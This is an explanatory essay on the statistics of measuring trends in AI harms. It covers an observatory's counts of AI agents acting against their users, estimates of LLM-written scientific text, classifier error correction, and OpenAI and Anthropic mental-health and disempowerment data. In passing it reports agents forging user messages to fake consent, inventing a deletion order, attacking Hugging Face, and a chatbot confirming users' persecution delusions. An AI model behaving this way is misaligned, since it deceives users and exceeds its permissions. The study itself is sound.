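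That is still a good result for ranking posts, which was one purpose of the scores. It is less useful for counting incidents, because the count depends on the boundary between 4 and 5, and quadratic weights barely penalise confusing the two. If the experts had given half of the posts a 1 and the other half a 4, there would have been no incidents. A model that agreed on the 1s but scored every 4 as a 5 would report 26 false incidents and still have a kappa of 0.92.

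The check also cannot establish how many of the 895 reports are false. The model read 183,420 posts, so if it wrongly passed only 0.3% of them, it would have produced about 550 false reports, well over half the total. Even if the 52 test posts had all been randomly chosen non-cases and the model had rejected every one, its error rate could still be nearly 6% (3 ÷ 52), about twenty times as high. The researchers would need to test about 1,000 random non-cases, without a single error, to rule out a rate of 0.3%. Experts could instead read a random 100 of the 895 reports, which would be much less work and would show to within about ten percentage points what share are genuine.

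### More posts, or more incidents per post?

People posted more about misbehaving AI in general during these months, which alone would have raised the count. The researchers used two benchmarks to allow for this. Screened posts rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 in the first window to 53,449 in the last. Posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, from 151,683 to 192,479.

In the first window, about one screened post in 480 became an incident. At the same rate, the last window would have produced

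65 ÷ 31,159 × 53,449 ≈ 111 incidents

The actual number of incidents was 319. The increase in posts therefore accounts for 46 of the 254 additional incidents, but not the other 208.

The rate of false reports can't have been a constant 0.3%, because the first window would then have contained about 93 false reports, more than the 65 incidents found in it. A constant rate could have been no higher than about 0.2%, which would have produced at most about 111 false reports in the last window. The rate could therefore have averaged 0.3% over the five months only if it was lower at the start and rose later.

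AI agents may be acting against their users more often, but the 208 unexplained incidents are only one in 257 of the posts screened in the last window. Perhaps users began posting clearer screenshots, or learned to describe any bug as deception. If either change raised the scores of that small fraction of posts from 4 to 5, the whole surplus would come from how people report failures. This is a serious possibility because 516 incidents scored exactly 5. Counting only the 182 incidents that scored 6 or more would be a useful test. If those also rose about fivefold, a shift in scores from 4 to 5 would be a much weaker explanation.

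Another weakness of the benchmarks is that both include complaints about chatbots, which usually have no access to a user's files or databases. If the number of people on X who use coding agents had grown fivefold while chatbot use grew slowly, incidents would have risen about fivefold and general complaints would hardly have changed. The comparison is good evidence that the rise in reported incidents reflects more than general grumbling about AI, but it can't show that each agent became more dangerous.

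### Are the days independent?

The researchers tested for a rise by comparing daily incident counts, which averaged 2.0 in the first window and 10.0 in the last. A Mann–Whitney test compares each of the 32 early days with each of the 32 late ones and counts the pairs in which the later day had more incidents, with ties counting as half. The total was 1,017 out of 1,024. Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the averages by its standard error, gave 10.29. If the underlying level of incidents had not changed, and the tests' assumptions held, results this extreme would occur less than once in 100 billion tries.

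Both tests assume the days are independent, but incidents tend to cluster. Removing duplicates doesn't solve this, because one faulty release or famous case can lead to posts about many separate events.

In the extreme case where all seven days of a week rise and fall together, each window would contain between four and five independent observations instead of 32, and the t-value would fall to about 3.9 (10.29 ÷ √7). That would still be significant at the usual 5% level, so the two windows really did differ.

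However, two months are too few to show how much the level normally varies from month to month, which is the kind of overdispersion that matters most for a trend. The observatory's later counts give some idea of this variation.

### July's record

On 28 August 2026, the observatory announced that it had recorded 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The examples included agents that inserted forged user messages to simulate consent, and one that invented an order to delete a source-code folder by imitating its user's writing style. Press coverage, such as The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), presented July as a peak. The OECD's incident monitor also listed the announcement, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

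The record was for the 30 days to 7 August, which had 338 incidents, or 11.3 a day, according to observatory figures relayed by Sina. The previous peak was 10.5 a day, in March. The different period mostly explains why there was a record even though July averaged 9.9 incidents a day, slightly fewer than the 10.0 a day in the original study, which found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March. July may also have been the highest calendar month, if the earlier peak was split between February and March.

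The new record was only slightly above the March peak. If the March peak was also a 30-day average, it came to about 315 incidents, 23 fewer than the new one. Two Poisson counts of that size typically differ by about 26, so these figures are compatible with no growth between March and August.

They also show a fall that the headlines left out, to 5.3 incidents a day in June, about half the rate in the study's last month. The rate was probably lower in spring too, but how much lower depends on which period the observatory's total of 1,664 covers. Sina gives it as the number identified by 9 August, while Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 for 2026 alone. Subtracting the incidents already counted for other periods leaves about five a day between mid-March and the end of May if the total began in October 2025, and seven or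 eight if it began in January 2026.

July's near-doubling was mostly a return to the level of late winter. The jump was too large to be chance under the Poisson model, which gives a 95% range of 1.6 to 2.4 for the ratio of July's rate to June's. But the rate can halve and then double within a few months, so it shouldn't be extrapolated from July alone. The evidence for an increase since autumn 2025 is stronger, because even June had 2.6 times as many incidents a day as the study's first month.

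All of this assumes the observatory kept its method the same. Its search relies partly on a list of AI model names, which needs updating whenever a company releases a new model. The count would be lower while a name was missing and would rise once it was added. Replacing the scoring model could also move posts across the cutoff score of 5.

Arab48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the observatory has also found a growing share of incidents in the more serious grades for deception and misalignment, although most cases still cause little harm. A share depends less than a count on how many people are posting. But in the original study, the 0-to-9 score combined the seriousness of the behaviour with the quality of the evidence, so the same act could get a higher score if users posted better screenshots. The study's scoring instructions also asked for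 a separate harm score, from none to catastrophic. Tracking that score monthly would be a better way to measure whether the incidents are getting worse.

### Use, capability, reporting or propensity

Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that their data can't identify the cause of the rise. They offer four possibilities: people used more agents, the models became more capable, users changed what they reported, or the models became more inclined to misbehave.

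These causes multiply, so modest changes in each can produce a large rise. If the use of agents grew 2.5-fold, users posted 1.5 times as large a share of failures, and more capable agents with wider access created 1.3 times as many opportunities for trouble per task, the count would rise 4.9-fold (2.5 × 1.5 × 1.3) without any change in the models' tendency to misbehave. Very few failures reach X, partly because many employers would forbid their staff to share a transcript, so changes in reporting could have an especially large effect on the count.

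The dates of new releases also don't show which explanation is right. The researchers list ten new models and agent tools released between November 2025 and March 2026, so a rise at almost any point in the study would have closely followed a release. Other evidence could distinguish between the explanations.

| Explanation | What would have changed | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| More agents in use | More tasks, with the same risk in each | Monthly numbers of agent tasks for each product |
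| More capable models | Longer jobs with wider access, so more can go wrong | Incident rates for jobs of similar length and with the same permissions |
| Changed reporting | Users post a larger share of failures | A fixed panel of developers, asked each month what went wrong and whether they posted it |
| Changed propensity | Newer models disobey or conceal more often in the same situation | Old and new models run on identical tasks |

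AI companies hold most of the data on use and permissions. Arab48 reports that Tommy Shaffer Shane, the study's lead author, has asked them to disclose the incidents they find, including minor cases and near misses. Outsiders could run the panel without the companies' help. A few hundred developers who use agents every day would probably be enough, since they would report common failures as well as dramatic ones.

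General growth in use or capability can't explain the whole pattern, because the count fell between March and June. People are very unlikely to have halved their use of coding agents in that time, and the models didn't become less capable. Something more volatile must have affected the count, such as public attention, a faulty product that its maker later fixed, or a wave of new users who gave OpenClaw too much access and then became more careful. Eastern Eye reports that most of the cases recorded in 2026 came from software developers, so the habits of one fairly small group could change the total considerably.

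The July rise has at least two plausible explanations. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that month, and its Sol version had taken more severe unwanted actions than its predecessor when the company ran both on the same tasks. That would be a real change in propensity. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also made headlines in July, which could have prompted users to look for misbehaviour and post about it.

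If the new model caused the rise, most of the additional incidents should involve OpenAI's products. If publicity caused it, reports about Claude, Gemini and other agents should also have risen, mainly after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The observatory could check this without any data from the companies, because the original study already extracted product names and dates to find duplicates.

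## Can a trend be measured when no single case can be classified?

The count of agents acting against their users depended on a language model's score for each post on X, and a one-point difference could add or remove an incident. But it is often easier to estimate what share of a large group has some property than to decide whether one member has it. For example, a teacher needs evidence about a particular student to accuse them of using ChatGPT, but not to estimate how many students use it.

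Machine-written text in research is the best-studied example. Nobody can prove from the wording alone that a language model wrote a particular abstract, because some scientists also like the words that models use often. But archives hold millions of dated papers, many from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so researchers can see how the wording of the whole literature has changed.

Suppose a word appears in 1% of human-written sentences, 10% of machine-written sentences, and 1.9% of sentences in a mixed collection. If α is the machine-written share of the collection, then 1.9 = (1 − α) × 1 + α × 10, so α is 10%. In every 1,000 sentences, about 9 of the 900 human ones and 10 of the 100 machine ones contain the word, so a sentence with the word is about as likely to be human as machine-written. Yet a collection of 30,000 sentences would be enough to estimate the machine-written share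 to within about two percentage points.

Larger collections reduce only random error. If people actually use the word in 1.2% of their sentences, the true share is 8%, but the estimate would still be 10% after adding a billion more sentences.

### Fitting a mixture

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, applied this reasoning to peer reviews, the reports that experts write on papers submitted to a conference. They used thousands of adjectives together, because adjectives gave the most stable results. Reviews from before ChatGPT showed how often people use each adjective. To find out how often a language model uses each one, the researchers had it review the same papers under the same instructions.

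They then calculated how probable each sentence would be if a person had written it, P(x), and if a model had, Q(x). To get P(x), they multiplied together the human frequency of every adjective in the sentence and, for every adjective not in it, the probability of its absence. They calculated Q(x) in the same way from the model's frequencies. A collection in which a share α comes from a model follows the mixture (1 − α)P + αQ, and the best estimate of α is the value that maximises

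L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

where the sum runs over all the sentences. Most sentences are about equally probable under P and Q and barely affect the result. One that is much more probable under Q pulls the estimate up, but the method never has to decide who wrote it.

Multiplying the frequencies treats adjectives as independent, which they aren't, so the researchers tested the method on mixtures they made with known shares between 0 and 25%. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points for one conference and 2.4 for another on a different subject. On the same tests, the best program for classifying individual texts had errors of 6.2 and 11.2 points.

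The estimate rose from 1.6% of review sentences before ChatGPT to 10.6% afterwards at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and from 1.9% to 9.1% at NeurIPS, another large one. The earlier figures are almost certainly errors, since ChatGPT didn't exist yet, so they show what the method reports when there is little or no AI-written text. Reviews for the Nature group of journals showed no significant rise. The method also allows comparisons between groups without anyone being accused. For example, the estimated share was higher among reviews submitted in the last three days before the deadline.

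These percentages don't show that reviewers let a model judge the papers. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only the spelling and grammar of human reviews, the estimate hardly changed, but reviews that a model had expanded from an outline counted as machine-written. That would include a review by someone who had read the paper closely and written ten bullet points for the model to expand.

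A follow-up paper, *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), covered 1.12 million papers. In computer-science abstracts, the share of sentences modified by language models rose from 2.4% in November 2022, about the method's false-positive level, to 22.5% in September 2024. In mathematics, it rose from 2.5% to 7.7%.

The estimated level depends heavily on the reference texts. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) note that two mixture studies of computer-science abstracts from early 2024 estimated 18% and 35%. They attribute the gap to the prompts and models each team used to produce its machine text.

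The baseline for human writing can be wrong too. If scientists in one country have always written "crucial" more often than others, using a worldwide baseline will cause some of their own writing to be counted as machine text, and the estimate will rise whenever they publish more. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tests for this by comparing a pooled baseline with a separate one for each country and field. It also runs the method on papers from 2021 as a placebo, because any machine text the method finds there must be an error.

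### Projecting the old vocabulary forward

A second approach does not require imitating machine text. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, tracked word frequencies in 14 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They projected each word's earlier frequency forward and treated the excess over that projection as the effect of language models. Epidemiologists estimate excess deaths the same way, by comparing deaths in a pandemic year with the number expected from earlier years. Covid changed what biomedical researchers wrote about, but it affected their vocabulary less than language models did.

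Kobak and colleagues concluded that models had processed at least 10% of the abstracts from 2024, and a later version of the work raised this to 14%. Both figures are now out of date. Holzwarth and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, use the word "these" to show why such figures are minimums. By December 2025, the word appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. The difference of 17 percentage points is a minimum for the share of abstracts that a model had helped with, because some model-assisted abstracts would have contained "these" anyway and others still don't contain it.

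Let h be the expected human frequency of the word, m its frequency in abstracts written with a model's help, and β the share of such abstracts. The observed frequency q is then (1 − β)h + βm, which gives

β = (q − h) ÷ (m − h)

Nobody can observe m, but it can't exceed 100%, so β must be at least (q − h) ÷ (1 − h). For "these", this minimum is 17 ÷ 67, or 25%.

The researchers get closer to the true share by using groups of words and counting a paper if it contains at least one word from the group. With a large enough group, nearly every assisted paper counts, so m approaches 100% and the minimum approaches the true share. If the group is too large, nearly every human-written paper counts as well, which leaves no surplus to measure. The researchers tried groups of many sizes and kept the one with the highest minimum among those with a small statistical error.

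By this method, a model helped with at least part of 19% of full papers in 2023, 52% in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 89% in December 2025. Longer texts are more likely to count, because help with any part is enough. In random 255-word passages, the December figure was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

These estimates are very sensitive to the projected baseline. To compare countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed group of words, and 95% of all papers from 2025 contained at least one of them. Their estimate of 68% for that group implies that about 84% of papers would have contained at least one of the words without language models. If people had picked up enough of the new vocabulary to raise that share to 90%, the estimate would fall to 50%. In mostly English-speaking countries, where the words were already common, raising the expected share by one percentage point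 would cut the estimate from 37% to about 25%.

The researchers tested their method on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two points. But the simulation treated the human frequencies as known, so it couldn't reveal an error in the projection, where one is most likely. A survey they cite is better support because it doesn't depend on word frequencies. In mid-2025, more than 70% of respondents told the publisher Wiley that they used language models for help with writing.

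*More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026), the newest estimate, puts the share at 20% in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. The statistical error for 2025 is 8 points in either direction. Uncertainty about what people would have written without models is about three times as large, because other ways of projecting that baseline would add as much as 26 points.

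| Source | Texts | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | At least 10% in 2024, later revised to 14% |
| Liang and colleagues | Sentences in computer-science abstracts | 22.5% in September 2024 |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | 52% in 2024, 77% in 2025, 89% in December 2025 |
| *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* | Astronomy papers | 20% in 2024, 54% in 2025, 87% in early 2026 |

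Measured use in biomedicine rose more than sixfold, from 14% for 2024 to 89% for December 2025, mostly because the later figure comes from a newer method and from full papers instead of abstracts. Within the newer method, the share rose by about half between 2024 and 2025.

Trends measured with a single method are more trustworthy than levels. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applied two procedures to engineering abstracts. One gave 15.3% for 2024 and 26.9% for 2025, and the other gave 11.9% and 18.8%. The levels differ, but the increases are similar, at about 1.8-fold and 1.6-fold.

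Publication also lags behind writing. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, notes that authors may have written a journal article six to twelve months before it appears, but a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) only a few weeks before. The 89% for December 2025 therefore mostly describes how biomedical researchers wrote in the first half of that year.

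Help with wording isn't a harm in itself, but the same method can measure harms such as invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for references to papers that don't exist. A reference that matches nothing in the databases may be a model's invention, or it may have a misspelt title or cite an obscure report. Unmatched references existed before ChatGPT, so the researchers counted only the increase over the earlier level. They estimate that four large collections of papers added about 147,000 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. In most of the affected papers, only a modest share of the references were invented, so few papers would have stood out on their own.

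### Correcting a classifier's count

Many AI risks have no characteristic words to search for, so analysts have a classifier label each conversation or report. Even if individual labels are unreliable, they can give a good estimate of the total if someone has measured how often the classifier errs. Analysts correct the count for these errors with the Rogan-Gladen method, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

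Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone. If the true share of cases is θ, the classifier flags

flagged share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term is the real cases it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

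This is the excess-vocabulary formula with the classifier's flag in place of the word. The false-alarm rate, which is how often the flag appears in non-cases, replaces h, and the sensitivity, which is how often it appears in cases, replaces m.

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.2% flags 1.0% of conversations in one period and 1.4% in the next. The true shares are then 0.25% and 0.76%, so a 40% rise in flags reflects a tripling of real cases. But if the specificity fell to 98.8% in the second period, the true share was still 0.25%, and the increase in flags came entirely from false alarms.

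| Per 100,000 conversations | First period | Second period, same specificity | Second period, specificity 98.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 253 | 758 | 254 |
| True cases flagged | 202 | 606 | 203 |
| False alarms | 798 | 794 | 1,197 |
| Total flagged | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 |

Four-fifths of the classifier's flags in the first period are wrong, even though it is right about 99.2% of non-cases, because non-cases outnumber cases here by hundreds to one. The problem mostly disappears when the condition is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents and flagged 26.1% of them. Correcting for a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2% gives a share of 26.5%. A 0.4-point drop in specificity would change that share by less than half a point.

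To measure such a slip directly, with an 80% chance of telling a specificity of 99.2% from one of 98.8%, people would have to check roughly 10,000 non-cases from each period. Reading the flagged conversations takes much less work. In the first period, 20% of them are real cases. In the second period, that share would rise to 43% if the rise is genuine, or fall to about 15% if the classifier has slipped. A random sample of 100 flagged conversations from the second period would be enough to tell these apart, although it wouldn't show whether the classifier had started to miss more cases.

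Calibration sets are often much smaller than the correction needs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of review comments made similar points, and measured its specificity on 94 pairs that were not similar. The model misjudged three, for a specificity of 96.8%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. The study correctly carries this uncertainty through to its final estimates. Similar pairs were also fairly common in that study. For a condition that affects one conversation in a thousand, an error of a few percentage points in specificity would be much larger than the rate itself, making the rate impossible to measure.

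If the flagged share is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number of cases, according to *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024). Analysts usually report zero instead, but a negative result is a sign that the assumed specificity is wrong. The formula becomes unstable when a classifier is weak, because the denominator approaches zero. Reusing an old calibration on a new model's output assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rate on the old and new models' output, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

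### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic has used a classifier to look for a rising risk in its own usage logs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies "disempowerment", in which a conversation leads users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these outcomes. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government is spying on them, or write every message that a user sends to a partner.

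The researchers took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded those with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these from "none" to "severe" on each of the three kinds of disempowerment potential, and on four conditions that might make it worse, such as the user's vulnerability. Severe ratings were most common for the potential to distort a user's view of reality, at 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

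That percentage is about 1,140 conversations, so wrong ratings for about 1% of the 110,233 that Opus read could account for all of them. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on the seven scales. The ratings matched those labels exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time, but 50 conversations, like the 52 test posts from X, are too few to rule out this possibility. The severe cases are unlikely to all be false, since the researchers describe groups of conversations in which Claude repeatedly confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. But they don't claim precise rates.

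One week of conversations can't show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured the trend using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, sampled by month from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs or acted on them also became more common in the summer, then declined towards the end of the period.

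The researchers ran the same classifier and instructions on every month, so an update to the classifier can't explain the rise. They also found that conversations about riskier subjects, such as relationships and health, became more common. But the rate also rose within those subjects, so the shift in subjects explains only part of the increase.

Several other explanations are possible. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out shortly before the sharpest rise, and a new model could have behaved differently. But the increase took several months, and a change in the model alone should have had its full effect soon after release. Users may also have come to trust Claude more and disclosed more about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started using or rating it.

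A change in which conversations users rate could also produce a rise. People often press thumbs down because a chatbot got something wrong, and such errors become rarer as models improve. With fewer complaints about errors, every other kind of conversation would make up a larger share of the sample. Conversations with disempowerment potential also received more approval than average, so the measured rate would rise if happy users began to rate more often. Calculating the trend separately for thumbs up and thumbs down would test for that.

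A fixed classifier can still make different errors on different material. If conversations grew longer in 2025, each one gave Opus more chances to find something questionable. The 96% agreement doesn't settle this, because it counts "mild" and "moderate" ratings as agreeing, and the boundary between them is the one that matters for the trend. Reading some flagged conversations from the start and end of the period would help, if privacy allows. Anthropic could test whether the model was responsible for the rise by giving the same opening messages to its older and newer models, much as OpenAI did with its coding agents.

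### When the measuring instrument drifts

All these methods rely on a word or a flag meaning the same thing throughout the series, and that assumption gets weaker every year because language models change their style. According to *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, the word "delve" peaked in assisted papers in 2024 and has since fallen back towards its old level, while "underscore" and "notably" were still becoming more common in 2026. Tracking only "delve" would wrongly suggest that astronomers were using language models less.

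For example, the word from the start of this section appeared in 10% of machine sentences and 1% of human ones, so a frequency of 1.9% implied a machine share of 10%. Suppose a new model uses the word in only 5% of its sentences, and the machine share doubles to 20%. The word's overall frequency falls to 1.8%. An analyst who still assumes 10% for machine text will calculate a share of 9% and report a slight decline instead of a doubling.

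The astronomy paper handles this by letting the assisted vocabulary change from year to year and calibrating it each year on papers whose authors declare that they used a model. This is sensible, but authors who declare their use may use a model more heavily, or differently, than those who don't.

There is some evidence that people have begun to use the words that models use often, even in speech, which makes human text look machine-written. Other writers deliberately avoid those words. Holzwarth and colleagues believe that both effects are smaller and slower than that of direct editing. That was probably true in 2023, but the projection becomes less reliable each year, and papers from before ChatGPT can't show how people would write today. There is no equivalent earlier record for chatbot conversations.

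Classifiers also change, often because a company replaces the model behind them. The best check is to keep a fixed sample from the first period and score it again with the new classifier. Any difference in the scores must come from the classifier, because the conversations are the same. Here is an invented example with 10,000 conversations from each period.

| | Flagged in first-period sample | Flagged in second-period sample |
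|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| New classifier | 1.4% | 1.5% |

An organisation that switched classifiers between the periods would report a rise from 1.0% to 1.5%. If it used either version for both periods, the rise would be only 0.1 points, well within the range of chance for samples of this size. The organisation should therefore publish both series for a while after an upgrade. It should also save the old scores, because it may not be able to rerun the old model once the developer withdraws it.

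Re-scoring an old sample of conversations catches changes in the classifier but not in the conversations. The sample contains no new slang, no new kinds of role-play and no output from models released since, so a classifier could label it perfectly and still mislabel this year's conversations. To catch those errors, people have to label some new conversations in every period, including a few that the classifier didn't flag.

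## What can be concluded when there is no record from before?

Unlike research papers, conversations with chatbots have no record from before ChatGPT. OpenAI published its first large estimate of distress among its users in October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, when hundreds of millions of people were already using it. The company gave no earlier figure for comparison.

### OpenAI's estimates

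OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in an average week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of abnormally high energy and little sleep). About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and the same share showed unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group, so the shares can't be added together.

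Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million. That gives

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people

with possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. The same calculation gives 1.2 million people for suicidal planning.

The 0.07% is the share of users OpenAI's system flagged, not the share diagnosed. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis, points out that outsiders can't tell whether these users had psychosis or delusions associated with AI. OpenAI warned that small differences in method can change such rare figures considerably, and that it accepts some false positives to catch enough real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one in every 1,400 healthy users, false positives alone would produce the whole 0.07%. Correcting for them requires the classifier's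 sensitivity and specificity, which OpenAI's post doesn't give.

Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, called the release a "great first step" but criticised it for not comparing its figures with previous months, as Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens* reported. The technology newsletter Platformer hoped for updated figures within six months or a year.

A year later, OpenAI's main publications on the subject do not include them. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new safeguards and gives a new user total, more than 900 million a week, but no new percentages. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts weekly users above one billion and presents a test of how well models answer. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, the test uses 1,215 synthetic conversations, and its mix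 of topics doesn't reflect how often each comes up on ChatGPT. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) says the company's first report on teenagers, in October 2026, covered time spent, which averaged under 15 minutes a day.

If the share stayed at 0.07%, growth to one billion users would have raised the weekly number from 560,000 to 700,000, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the share stayed the same. Adler has warned that AI companies tend to publish findings that reflect well on them, so even a new figure would be hard to interpret if the company chose when to release it.

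### Why one weekly share can't show a rise or an effect

Showing a rise takes two measurements, and there is only one. The general population is a poor substitute for the missing one, because health surveys usually report yearly figures and this figure is weekly. If the same 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly share would also be 0.07%. If different users did so each week, it would be 52 × 0.07%, or 3.6%. The yearly share could be anywhere in between, and that range is wide enough to make ChatGPT's users look either healthier or sicker than almost any population.

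The two figures also measure different conditions. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a government study in which 18.1% of American adolescents had a major depressive episode in 2023, while OpenAI's 0.15% covers users whose chats indicate suicidal planning. Most people with depression are not planning suicide, and many who are would never tell a chatbot, so OpenAI's lower figure doesn't show that ChatGPT users are doing well.

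Users also differ from the population, partly because distress can lead people to chatbots. Suppose 0.05% of all adults are in a psychotic or manic episode in a given week, and that people in an episode are 1.4 times as likely as others to open ChatGPT. The share among users will then be 0.07% even if the chatbot has harmed nobody. If people in an episode were instead half as likely to open it, a population share of 0.14% would also produce 0.07% among users, and an analyst might miss real harm because the share among users is lower.

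Individual cases don't settle which came first. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose manic episode was due to substance use. A chatbot then appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. The chatbot may have worsened his condition without causing it, but OpenAI would count him the same way as someone whose delusions began in the chat.

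### What health records and surveys add

Doctors' notes avoid some of these problems, because a clinician has at least met the patient. Psychiatrists at Aarhus University searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients in one Danish region, from September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, according to *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026). Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbots might have harmed 38 of the patients, most often by worsening delusions (11 patients). They also found 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as learning about their symptoms.

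By coincidence, 38 out of 54,000 is also 0.07%. Unlike OpenAI's figure, this is the share of psychiatric patients for whom somebody wrote down a possible harm at any time in almost three years.

The number of notes describing possible harm rose over the period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff. That part could be large, because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots. If only one patient in ten had used one, the notes mention chatbot use for about 2% of those users. The three months of records from before ChatGPT's release can't serve as a baseline, since nobody could have written "ChatGPT" in a note before it existed. A usable baseline would be the number of patients with worsening delusions from any cause.

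An American study includes a better comparison. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* covers patients with psychosis at Vanderbilt University Medical Center whose records mentioned AI between December 2022 and April 2026. Three raters sorted 73 patients into groups.

| Group | Patients |
|---|---|
| "AI psychosis", in which the chatbot appeared to play a part | 28 |
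| Neutral use of AI | 17 |
| Delusions about AI, with no record of using a chatbot | 28 |

In the first group, 17 of the 28 patients (60.7%) were having their first psychotic episode, significantly more than in the other two groups. This could mean that chatbots are most dangerous early in the illness, that people in a first episode are younger and use chatbots more, or that their doctors take a fuller history. The raters most often judged that the chatbot had amplified an existing condition.

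The researchers also report that most of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, an especially agreeable model, in May 2024. This alone is weak evidence that GPT-4o contributed to the cases. About 23 of the study's 40 months came after the release, so we would expect most cases to fall in that period even at a constant rate. ChatGPT also gained many users in those months.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports of harm through a survey. Respondents suspected a first episode of mental illness in 44.9% of cases and reported previous mental illness in 32.4%. Among the 102 cases with delusions, the most common belief was that the AI was conscious. The survey is useful for describing such episodes, but people answered because they had a harm to report, so it can't show how common these episodes are.

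Surveys of the general public measure exposure better. The research organisation RAND asked Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had used chatbots for psychological advice. The share who had rose from 13% in early 2025 to 19% that November, according to TRT Haber's *Araştırma*. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents chosen at random, that increase is more than three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But a rise in use isn't necessarily a rise in harm, and most respondents found the advice helpful. The Brown University School of Public Health (2025) also noted that the first survey didn't record whether the advice concerned a diagnosed illness.

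None of these studies shows that chatbots have made psychosis more common. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that existing evidence can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Better evidence would need a substitute for the missing baseline.

### Scoring old material with today's test

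OpenAI could reconstruct the missing record by running its October 2025 classifier on a random sample of older conversations, much as Anthropic did with conversations that its users had rated. This works only if the surviving conversations resemble what people wrote at the time. If distressed users delete their chats more often than others, the estimate of the earlier share of distressed conversations will be too low, and the share can appear to rise even if it didn't.

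Outsiders can search public archives such as WildChat-4.8M, a collection of chatbot conversations. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a study that used a language model to find mental health conversations in WildChat, under both a narrow and a broad definition. When tested on 370 conversations labelled by people, the model found 87% of the mental health conversations and correctly ruled out 95% of the others. At those rates, a search for something as rare as the emergencies OpenAI reported would raise about 5,000 false alarms for every 70 real cases.

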